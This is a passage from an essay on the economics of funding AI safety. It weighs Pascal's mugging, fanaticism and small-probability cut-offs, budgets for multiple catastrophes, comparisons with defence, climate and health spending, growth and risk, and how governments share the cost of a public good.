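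Gardiner's requirement of realism is one reply. Researchers can describe in some detail how an AI system might escape human control, and they have some evidence from existing systems. The path from carbon limits to nuclear war is much more speculative. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He asks for consistency, which means that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Among the precautions that pass this test, he prefers those with the smallest side effects.

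Suppose a government must act on any threat with at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and applies the same threshold to its own responses. It would have to act on a 1% risk from AI. It could fund a research programme with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it couldn't impose a moratorium with a 0.5% chance of causing one, perhaps by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. These numbers are invented, but they show that a strong rule need not prevent all action. However, the government still has to estimate probabilities, which the rule was supposed to avoid, and it still doesn't know how much to spend.

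### Pascal's mugging

Manson compared arguments from mere possibility to Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they would gain everything if right and lose nothing if wrong. Critics make the same comparison with arguments for spending on AI risk, in which a small probability multiplied by an enormous stake outweighs ordinary concerns.

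*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) shows that the problem doesn't require infinite rewards. A mugger without a weapon claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), and he values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected reward is 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to Pascal, so he hands it over.

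Earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger was offering money, Pascal gave a one in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what was in the wallet, but a far lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. This was a defence, because a bigger promise is worth less if doubling it more than halves its credibility. Pascal gives up this defence when he names one probability for any promise the mugger might make. He also ignores the chance that some other magician would reward him just as richly for keeping the wallet, which is Manson's objection again.

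Tegmark's 1% probability is 100 trillion times as large as Pascal's. It also doesn't depend on a promise from someone who wants the money, although safety researchers who ask for grants have an interest in the answer. The argument resembles Pascal's case more closely when an advocate offsets a very low probability with an estimate of 10⁵² future people.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version of Pascal's mugging that involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act could affect it. His argument is harder to dismiss than the original mugger's. But refusing the pint could also affect the distant future, and there is no obvious reason to think that buying it would make the future better rather than worse. A safety programme has a known way of doing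 good, so its chances of helping and harming need not cancel out.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is difficult to keep the expected-value rule for ordinary risks and drop it for the mugger. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to swap that for one with a 99.9% × 99.9% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of winning, and dies that night.

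Each trade looks reasonable, but the whole series looks absurd. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of risky choices must have at least one of these unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** it gives up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, it refuses even a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
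- **Non-transitivity:** it can rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

The chance of winning falls to 1% after about 4,600 trades. Someone who wants to refuse the devil's trades only near the end can still accept all of these and give a 1% risk its full weight.

Recklessness is essentially what other philosophers call fanaticism, the view that any sure good is outweighed by some tiny chance of a large enough one. Most people regard fanaticism as a reason to reject any theory that implies it, but *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts it. Wilkinson imagines someone who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on speculative research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

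Wilkinson doesn't trust the intuition that this is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and another in which many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than a risk-free one. He calls it "clearly foolish" to treat 1% as zero. These results are good evidence against relying on intuition at 1%, but much weaker evidence that intuition is wrong at one in 10¹⁰⁰.

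His other arguments are about what a critic of fanaticism would have to accept. One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point more happy lives add almost nothing. The importance of helping people here could then depend on how many happy lives there were in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies, because those lives may already have brought the total close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that great things long ago in a remote galaxy could not make it unimportant to help hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty.

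Fanaticism has its own problems, as the St Petersburg game shows. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates 2ⁿ happy lives, where *n* is the number of tosses. There is a half chance of two lives, a quarter chance of four, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected total, which is therefore infinite, although every actual result is finite. A second game that adds one life to every result must be better than the original. But once a fanatic sees the second game's result, he would rather play the original game. According to Kosonen, he would pay $100 to swap. Since he can foresee this, he would also pay $50 in advance to prevent the offer, even though he could have kept the better game for free.

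*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the arguments from distant space and time used by Wilkinson and by Beckstead and Thomas. Kosonen draws on Russell's work to show that two principles in one argument for fanaticism are inconsistent with fanaticism. She concludes that the debate is unresolved.

A budget for AI safety can mostly avoid this dispute if it counts only people now alive. Their deaths would be an enormous but limited loss, equivalent for Americans to about 120 years of US GDP. Because the loss is limited, the expected value of preventing it shrinks along with the probability. At one chance in 10¹⁰⁰, preventing it is worth far less than a cent.

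### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to resist the mugger is to treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century for the St Petersburg game. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends a modern version. Monton argues that maximising expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death, because they chase prizes that almost never come. Wilkinson reports that Monton also argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for their gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for someone's own life than for morality, since the fate of the world depends on the choices of very many people.

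Kosonen lists three proposed cut-offs. The naturalist Buffon chose the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet used the difference in the daily risk of death between a 37-year-old man and a 47-year-old man. Monton thinks each person may choose a cut-off within reason, and suggests a much lower one. The table's last column gives the value of removing a risk at each cut-off, if the loss is 120 years of US GDP.

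| Proposed by | Cut-off | How many times larger 1% is | Value of removing a risk at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $400 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | About 1,450 | $27 billion |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion | $2 |

A 1% risk is far above all three cut-offs, so the conclusion is the same as under the expected-value rule, and nobody can use the cut-offs to dismiss Tegmark's argument at its first step. The one in 2,000 chance that a programme saves the world, calculated earlier from illustrative figures, is also above all three.

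The higher cut-offs are unsuitable for governments, though they may be reasonable for one person's daily life. Buffon's cut-off would have the United States ignore a risk just below one in 10,000, even though removing it would be worth almost $400 billion. Monton's cut-off would hardly affect a government that valued only present lives, but it matters when the stakes are much larger, as with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one in 2 quadrillion chance of saving them all would be worth $50 million.

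Whether a risk falls below a cut-off also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 1% chance over 50 years is about one in 5,000 each year, which is above Buffon's cut-off, but about one in 1.8 million each day, which is below Condorcet's. Someone who assessed the risk daily could therefore ignore it for all 50 years. Kosonen describes the same problem for outcomes. If people describe outcomes in enough detail, the probability of every outcome falls below any cut-off.

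Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix they call tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end, except to break ties. With a cut-off of one in a million, the rule ignores the worst outcomes only if their combined chance is below one in a million. A 1% chance of extinction therefore still counts, however many different ways extinction could happen.

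But tail discounting is still vulnerable to money pumps, according to Kosonen. She gives an example for a related rule, which ignores anything a person knows will not happen. Someone holds a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize for guessing at least five numbers, and he could later swap it for one that pays a great prize only for guessing all seven. The second ticket looks worthless to him today because he regards seven as out of the question. He knows that if he guesses five, seven will no longer seem impossible and he will want to swap, so he pays now to prevent the swap. A government that ignores a remote danger could make a similar mistake by paying today to rule out a response that it would want after the first warning.

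Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, also argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages people's ability to choose rationally.

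The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends cut-offs on practical grounds. He argues that people have limited time and can't calculate every probability exactly, so they must be free to ignore those close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would apply to the cut-off. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything slightly above it, and by repeating the step they could ignore everything. Smith's approach is still sensible as a practical habit. A budget office can't investigate every imaginable disaster, and if it leaves one out to save time, it can add it back when evidence appears.

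### One chance in 40 billion

The critic can try again with a smaller unit. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If each dollar does an equal share of the work, a contribution of $10,000 has this chance of averting the catastrophe:

0.001 × ($10,000 ÷ $400 billion) = 1 in 40 billion

This probability is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's cut-offs but 50,000 times Monton's. A contribution would have to be smaller than 20 cents for its probability to fall below Monton's cut-off. At Shulman and Thornley's most cautious values, the $10,000 buys an expected benefit to Americans of about $16,000.

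In practice, gifts don't all contribute equally. A laboratory may need $1 million to start a project, so out of 100 gifts of $10,000, 99 might change nothing and one might decide whether the project goes ahead. If the project has a one in 400 million chance of averting the catastrophe, the average chance that a gift averts it is still one in 40 billion.

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on unlikely catastrophes to voting, which most people don't consider a form of mugging. Suppose a vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better government would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people. The vote is then worth an expected $3,300 to the country, though it will almost certainly make no difference.

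Kosonen uses the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth to show that disaster can follow if everyone ignores their own small contribution. Suppose a million defence systems each have an independent one in 200,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the probability that at least one hits is more than 99%. But if every operator applies Condorcet's cut-off, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes.

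The same mistake can excuse people who create a danger. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. An AI company could likewise dismiss a one in 200,000 chance of catastrophe from releasing a model, but 1,000 such releases by various companies would together carry a risk of about 0.5%.

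A government decides whether to fund the whole programme, so the programme is the natural unit for it to assess. The programme's chance of making a difference is one in 1,000, which is above every proposed cut-off. A private donor decides only about the $10,000, and may reasonably ask why the whole group's chance should matter. A donor who follows the expected-value rule doesn't need to consider the group's chance, because a small share of the benefit comes with an equally small share of the cost. The choice of unit matters only to someone who uses a cut-off. That person can avoid the asteroid disaster by looking at the group's chance, but then whether an operator should fire depends on how many other systems exist, even distant ones the operator can't affect.

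Grouping contributions doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. If a million people give him their wallets, the chance that he has magical powers stays about the same, because every gift depends on the same fact. Some of the doubt about AI safety is also shared, because all the contributions would fail if no research could control advanced AI. The estimate of 0.1 percentage points has to allow for that possibility.

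That estimate is also more questionable than the arithmetic based on it. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, $10,000 buys one chance in 40 trillion, with an expected benefit of about $16. The donor can then refuse because $10,000 is too much to pay for that benefit, and needs no special rule for small probabilities to do so.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman kept the standard rule of maximising expected utility but assumed a "thick tail", meaning that the worst outcomes are only slightly less likely than somewhat milder ones. Under his assumptions, people would give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future, a result known as the dismal theorem.

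Money matters more to people as they become poorer. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption will halve exactly once, a smaller chance that it will halve twice, and so on. The amount these outcomes add to today's value of a guaranteed future dollar is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the value of a dollar in that outcome, summed over all of them.

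If each further halving of consumption is a quarter as likely as the last, the chances are 1%, 0.25% and 0.0625%, and the dollar is worth 4, 16 and 64 times as much. Multiplying each chance by the corresponding value gives 0.04 every time, so the total grows without limit, as it does in the St Petersburg game. The next table compares three tails, without discounting, and shows the effect of a floor on consumption.

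| Chance of each further halving, compared with the last | Floor at a thousandth of today's consumption | Floor at a millionth | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| A quarter | $0.40 | $0.80 | Unlimited |
| A half | $41 | $42,000 | Unlimited |

In the last row, moving the floor from a thousandth to a millionth of today's consumption raises the answer a thousandfold, although nobody could measure how much a dollar would be worth to people that poor. Weitzman argued that tails are thick whenever people have to infer the range of possible outcomes from limited data, because they can't rule out that the range is much wider than it looks. He recognised that some limit must keep society from spending everything it has, and suggested relating it to the value of a statistical life. But the limit may then determine the result, so he thought economists should be much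 less confident in cost-benefit analyses that ignore extreme outcomes.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in the same year that the theorem holds only if the tail is thick enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition was unrealistic, because it implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of total ruin. No society behaves like that towards asteroids, and the NASA search cost only a few million dollars a year. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn and respond as a danger develops. Climate policy doesn't have to be right in its first year, since governments can cut emissions faster if warming is worse than expected.

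His objection about ruin also applies to AI. Extinction doesn't make an extra dollar infinitely valuable, because nobody is left to spend it. Weitzman's result is still a reason to be cautious about models such as Growiec and Prettner's, where the answer depends heavily on how far today's consumption is above subsistence.

Nordhaus's point about learning is less reassuring for AI than for the climate. If machines improved as quickly as Good imagined, governments might have only months to notice a problem and correct it, which is a reason to prepare earlier.

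## Weighing the budget against other risks and other uses

If society spent 1% of GDP on every threat with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a hundred such threats would consume the whole economy. But many of these threats would get little or nothing, because a threat warrants spending only if the money would reduce it cheaply enough. Others would need little, like NASA's search for large asteroids at a few million dollars a year. Still, some threats are both serious and expensive to reduce, and society has to pay for protection against all of them out of the same income.

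### Why separate budgets don't add up

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows why a government can't judge such threats one at a time. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption at that date. Society can prevent either one by giving up a share of its consumption both now and then. The coefficient of risk aversion is 2.

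If only one catastrophe threatened, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If a second also threatened, they would give up 40% to prevent the first alone, because they would expect to be poorer and value each dollar more. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%, since the first sacrifice makes the second more painful.

Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because 40% is more than 35%. But once society has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains. That is less than its cost, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

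For longer lists, let *w* be the most that people would pay to remove a threat and τ the actual cost, both as a permanent share of consumption. With a coefficient of risk aversion η above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert these into welfare terms:

benefit *B* = (1 − *w*)^(1 − η) − 1

cost *K* = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The best set of projects maximizes (1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s). Because benefits add while costs multiply, each project on the list makes the next one harder to justify.

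Starting with the worst danger and working down the list can also fail. In another of their examples, preventing one catastrophe costs 33% of consumption and is worth 50%, while preventing each of two others costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than preventing the first alone, but the best choice is to prevent only the two smaller ones.

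The same rule applies to the objection about a hundred threats. Suppose removing each threat would cost 1% of consumption, and people would give up 2% to remove any one of them alone. With risk aversion of 2, they would give up at most 67% to remove all hundred. The best plan removes about 50 threats and costs about 40% of consumption. With risk aversion of 4, it removes 17 and costs 16%. The budget never reaches 100%, but it can be very large if there are a hundred threats of this size.

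### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers. The table gives their estimates, and the last four columns show the results for risk aversion of 2 and 4.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of prevention | Worth at 2 | Worth at 4 | Prevent at 2? | Prevent at 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | Yes | Yes |
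| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | No | No |

Each of the seven projects is worth more than it costs when judged alone, but the best set excludes two of them at the lower level of risk aversion and three at the higher. Either set costs about 11% of consumption. The best set includes climate only at the higher level, because a climate catastrophe is rare but severe and greater risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses.

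The table's inputs are too weak to use it as advice. The 2% cost of preventing mega-viruses is a guess, since Martin and Pindyck knew of no estimates. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one author's estimate of a 50% chance over ten years with other estimates of around 5%. They call their numbers speculative and largely illustrative.

Still, the method shows how much rival projects can increase the benefit a project needs to justify its cost. Suppose we add a programme against AI risk that costs 1% of consumption to the list. To be chosen alongside the other projects, its benefit when assessed alone has to be worth about 1.5% of consumption if risk aversion is 2, and about 5% if it is 4.

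### AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war

Martin and Pindyck leave out nuclear war and do not mention AI. Their model also assumes that catastrophes leave survivors who are poorer and can be struck again. They treat the death of 1% of the population as equivalent to a 5% fall in everyone's consumption. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains that the second figure is larger because people who die lose all their welfare, while a small fall in consumption reduces welfare only slightly. The conversion works for a disease that kills 3.5% of people, but for extinction it would give an impossible 500% fall in consumption.

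Extinction also reverses one of the effects in their model, where preventing a catastrophe that makes people poorer makes the next one less damaging to their welfare. Preventing a catastrophe that would kill everyone makes protection against other dangers more valuable, because people will live to benefit from it. Suppose AI and an engineered pandemic each have a 50% chance of ending humanity. Removing one danger raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other raises it to 100%, so the second step is worth twice as much as the first. Jones notes that other existential risks could change the best AI budget in this way, but only slightly if those risks are small. With two risks of 1%, the second step is worth only about 1% more than the first.

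Budgets for different risks still draw on the same GDP. Ord's estimates for the century imply risks per decade of about 1.05% for AI, 0.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.5% for nuclear war. Suppose that half of each risk is removable, that a nuclear war would kill five people in nine, and that spending is as effective as in the row of the earlier table where $1.1 trillion eliminates half the removable risk. The simple budget formula then gives about 1.3% of GDP a year for AI, 0.65% for pandemics and 0.6% for nuclear war, for ten years. At a risk aversion of 2, giving up another dollar after a total sacrifice of 2.5% hurts only about 5% more than giving up the first. A government could therefore set these three budgets almost separately, which it could not do if each needed 15% of GDP.

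The assumption that spending is equally effective against every risk is doubtful. A government can pay for vaccine factories on its own, but the danger of nuclear war depends largely on other governments, so more money may achieve little. Some measures also reduce several risks at once. Faster vaccine production, for example, would help against a natural virus, a terrorist's virus and one designed with AI. Martin and Pindyck treat such a measure as one project and count all its benefits together, which avoids paying for it twice.

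### What societies already spend

One percent of GDP is less than many countries spend on defence and more than the world spends on preventing pandemics. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put world military spending at $2.7 trillion in 2024. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year to prepare for pandemics, and that governments were spending much less than that.

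| Purpose | Yearly sum | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, 2024 | $2.7 trillion | 2.5% |
| Climate finance, 2023 | $1.9 trillion | 1.8% |
| Tegmark's 1%, applied to the world | $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| Pandemic preparedness, estimated need | $31 billion | 0.03% |

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee argues for more spending on AI safety by comparing it with the defence budget. By his figures, the United States spent about $820 billion on its military in 2024, while only about $0.1 billion went to AI safety. He says anyone who accepts this 8,000-fold difference must believe that AI is 8,000 times less dangerous than military threats. Current AI safety spending is probably nearer $2 billion, which would reduce the ratio to about 400.

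Readers objected that a budget should depend on what extra money would achieve, and that nobody had said what it would buy. Lee replied that a country facing an unfamiliar weapon, such as a swarm of drones that defeated every known defence, would hardly cut its military budget just because it had no solution yet. His reply supports paying for research, but not setting the military and AI safety budgets according to the size of each danger. If returns to both kinds of spending are logarithmic, the right ratio of the budgets is the ratio of what one more doubling of each would achieve. A 400-fold difference is then correct only if doubling the military budget would do 400 times as much good as doubling spending on AI safety. Lee may well be right that it would not, but we can't tell from the sizes of the two budgets alone.

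The defence comparison shows that a rich country can afford to spend 1% of GDP on protection against events that may never happen. It can't show that AI safety could usefully spend that much, because armies can buy more of the equipment they already use, and part of their spending only offsets that of rival armies.

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2021) estimates that people would give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. Even the estimated need for spending on preparedness is hundreds of times smaller, and it was calculated only after Covid-19 had killed millions. A small budget is therefore poor evidence that a danger is small. But the gap doesn't prove that governments should spend anything like 10%, because that figure is the most that would be worth spending, and cheap measures may remove much of the risk.

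The closest precedent for Tegmark's figure comes from climate policy. The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases at a fairly safe level would cost about 1% of world GDP a year by 2050. It also estimated that doing nothing would be as bad as losing at least 5% of GDP every year, and perhaps 20%. In 2008 Stern doubled his estimate of the cost to 2%, because the climate was changing faster than he had expected and emissions would have to fall further.

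The revision shows that such a figure can double in two years even when the remedy is well understood. Stern's team could price wind turbines, insulation and forests, then add up the cost of replacing dirtier alternatives. Nobody can yet do this for AI. Critics such as Nordhaus accepted that warming was harmful but rejected Stern's very low discount rate, and a higher rate made the damage look much smaller. Stern's 1% was also a cost to the whole economy, mostly through more expensive energy and different investments, whereas Tegmark's would be spent on study and protection. Much of today's climate finance similarly pays for solar farms and electric cars that earn money or replace other purchases. This spending shows that economies can redirect more than 1% of GDP to reducing a long-term danger when the money also produces something people want to buy.

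### The lives the same money could save

Money spent on AI safety can't also buy mosquito nets. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, has in recent years estimated that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, mostly by protecting young children from malaria and other diseases. Charities could not keep saving lives at that cost if they had $330 billion a year to spend. At $5,000 a life, that sum would save 66 million people a year, but only about 60 million people die each year from all causes.

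The best opportunities would run out long before that. The World Health Organization estimated that malaria programmes needed $8.3 billion in 2023 and received about $4 billion. Filling that gap would take little more than 1% of the $330 billion. The rest would have to go to hospitals, clean water and diseases that are harder to treat, where each life costs more to save.

Suppose the first $5 billion a year saves lives at $5,000 each, and that returns are logarithmic after that. The whole $330 billion then saves about 5.2 million lives a year at an average of about $64,000 each, and saving the last one costs $330,000. Over ten years the total is 52 million lives, or 0.65% of the 8 billion people alive today. An AI programme of the same size would have to lower the decade's risk of extinction by 0.65 percentage points to save as many people in expectation. If every life cost $5,000 to save,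 it would have to lower the risk by more than 8 points.

But a government can split its money between AI and health, so it should compare what the next billion would achieve in each. As long as cheap health projects remain unfunded, another $1 billion spent on them would save 200,000 lives. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.0025 percentage points (1 in 40,000). Cheap health projects would eventually run out, but that doesn't justify the last billion of an AI budget, because that money could go to the health projects that are still unfunded.

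The earlier logarithmic curve for AI research, with its upper limit of $1 trillion, can be used to estimate when money might save more lives elsewhere. If a solution would halve a 1% risk of extinction, the next dollar saves more lives in AI safety than in a programme that saves a life for $5,000, until total AI safety spending reaches about $22 billion. If the risk is 10%, that threshold rises to about $220 billion. Both figures cover the whole life of the AI safety programme, and even the larger one is less than 1% of US GDP for one year.

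This test is much stricter than the one American agencies use. Removing a 1% risk of death from every American is worth $48 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which is based on what Americans would pay for their own safety. Removing that risk from everyone in the world would save 80 million lives in expectation, but would be worth only $400 billion at $5,000 per life, the cost to a donor of saving lives where it is cheapest to do so.

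Anyone who counts future generations would set a lower bar for AI safety spending, because health programmes save people but don't change the risk of extinction. Counting years of life raises the bar, since the children whom malaria programmes save have more years ahead of them than the average person. The comparison is more relevant to charitable donors, who can give to either cause, than to Congress, which would be unlikely to send the money to malaria clinics abroad if it rejected an AI safety programme.

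### Does growth buy safety?

A large safety budget could slow economic growth, and growth may make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if dangerous technology already exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

Their first reason is that faster progress shortens the time people spend exposed to a danger. Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year until someone invents a good defence. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 18%. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 50 years and the total risk falls to about 10%. If progress stops before anyone finds the defence, the risk reaches 86% after 1,000 years and keeps rising.

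The second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them, but staying alive matters at least as much. With the preferences in Jones's model, doubling everyone's income would raise the value of a life from 180 years of consumption to about 400, and his rule of thumb for safety spending from 1.8% of income to about 4%. Risk may therefore rise as an economy develops and fall once people can afford protection. Economists call a similar pattern in pollution the Kuznets curve.

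Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) state the conditions in an earlier version of the paper. Acceleration has to be neutral between sectors, so that protective technology speeds up along with the dangerous kind. Governments have to respond reasonably well to the risk, and acceleration itself must not add much danger.

The last condition matters most for AI, because much of the danger may come from building and testing each new system. This is called transition risk (step risk in Gan's model), as opposed to state risk, which comes from existing technology. If each experiment has a fixed chance of going wrong, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk. But if doubling the speed makes each year more than twice as dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to check the results, faster growth increases the total. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*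 (2026), a business blog, the safest growth rate is then finite but positive, as long as some state risk exists. That rate could be well below the current one, so the blog's conclusion that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely doesn't follow.

Suppose that at today's speed, state risk contributes 4 percentage points to the total risk and transition risk contributes 1. If doubling the speed halves state risk and doubles transition risk, the total falls from 5 points to 4, so society should accelerate. If state risk instead contributes 1 point and transition risk 4, halving the speed lowers the total to 4 points.

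Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same distinction in another model of a single AI lab. Slowing down by itself adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, so it helps only if safety researchers make good use of the time. In one scenario, the lab first devotes all its computing power to safety and then follows its usual development path. If the research is productive enough, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't count against such a pause, because the pause delays the dangerous technology while protective research continues.

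Societies may also not become more cautious as they grow richer. In a forum discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that rival states may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Thorstad objects, in a *Summary* of his paper, that the model ties risk to consumption, although the worst risks probably come from technology. Aschenbrenner, who wrote the first version alone, conceded in it that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly. Growiec and Prettner model a world in which risk rises with consumption and nobody reduces it. With risk aversion well above 1, their planner would almost never accept the faster growth that AI brings.

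None of this is a good reason to postpone spending on AI safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, wealth reduces risk because people spend some of it on protection. Waiting to become richer also helps little if the danger is close, since growth of 2% a year raises income by only 22% in a decade. And the budget would slow growth only slightly. If spending 1% of GDP a year left the rest of the economy 1% smaller, people would reach each level of wealth about six months later.

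## Sharing the cost among governments and companies

A programme that prevented a global catastrophe would protect everyone, including people whose governments had paid nothing towards it. This makes it a public good, like a lighthouse. The governments that paid couldn't limit the protection to their own taxpayers, as they could with a vaccine.

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that a public good should be funded until the value of the last dollar spent, added up across everyone who benefits, falls to one dollar. The American budgets calculated earlier were based only on the benefits to Americans. The United States produces a little under 30% of the world's output, so if everyone in the world faces the same risk and values safety in proportion to income, it would receive about the same share of the benefit. A dollar that is only just worth spending for Americans would then be worth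 more than $3 to the world.

### Why countries would rather let others pay

Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion and is worth at least $646 billion to 330 million Americans, so the United States should buy it even if nobody else helps. A country with a tenth of the population and the same values would gain only about $65 billion, so it wouldn't buy the package alone. Ten such countries should buy it together, because each would pay $40 billion for that $65 billion benefit.

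But each of the ten would do better still if the other nine paid. Those nine would each pay $44 billion for a benefit of $65 billion, so they would probably go ahead, and the tenth would get its $65 billion without paying. Countries would have this reason to leave until only seven remained. If one of the seven left, the other six would receive combined benefits of $388 billion from a programme that costs $400 billion, so they would cancel it. Each of the seven therefore has a reason to stay, although it gains only about $7 billion after paying. Since every country would prefer to be one of the three that don't pay, the ten may never agree on who pays.

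Research is a harder case, because governments can fund any amount of it and no single contribution decides whether it happens. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries that face a removable expected loss of 0.6 years of their combined GDP, and that spending is as effective as in the earlier example, where the best budget is 1.2% of GDP a year for ten years. The first dollar returns $12 in total but only $1.20 to the country that spends it. That country's return falls to one dollar once total spending reaches 0.09% of GDP a year. Acting separately, the ten countries would stop there and eliminate 17% of the removable risk, compared with 92% under the best budget. With twenty countries, the first dollar would return only 60 cents to the country that spent it, so no country would spend anything.

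Cooperation can also justify a more expensive programme. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by the same amount as their package. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth funding for a coalition that shared the cost. If the European Union's roughly 450 million people valued their own safety at 40% of the American figure, their benefit would cover the rest of the cost.

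A coalition might reasonably ask every member for the same share of GDP. If people value safety in proportion to their income, then at a flat 1% each country would pay in proportion to what it gains.

### Experiments with a shared target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether groups can raise money to avoid a shared loss. Students played a game in groups of six, each starting with €40 of real money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group's target was €120, or €20 a head. If the group reached it, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If the group fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

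| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player's savings if everyone pays €20 | Each player's expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

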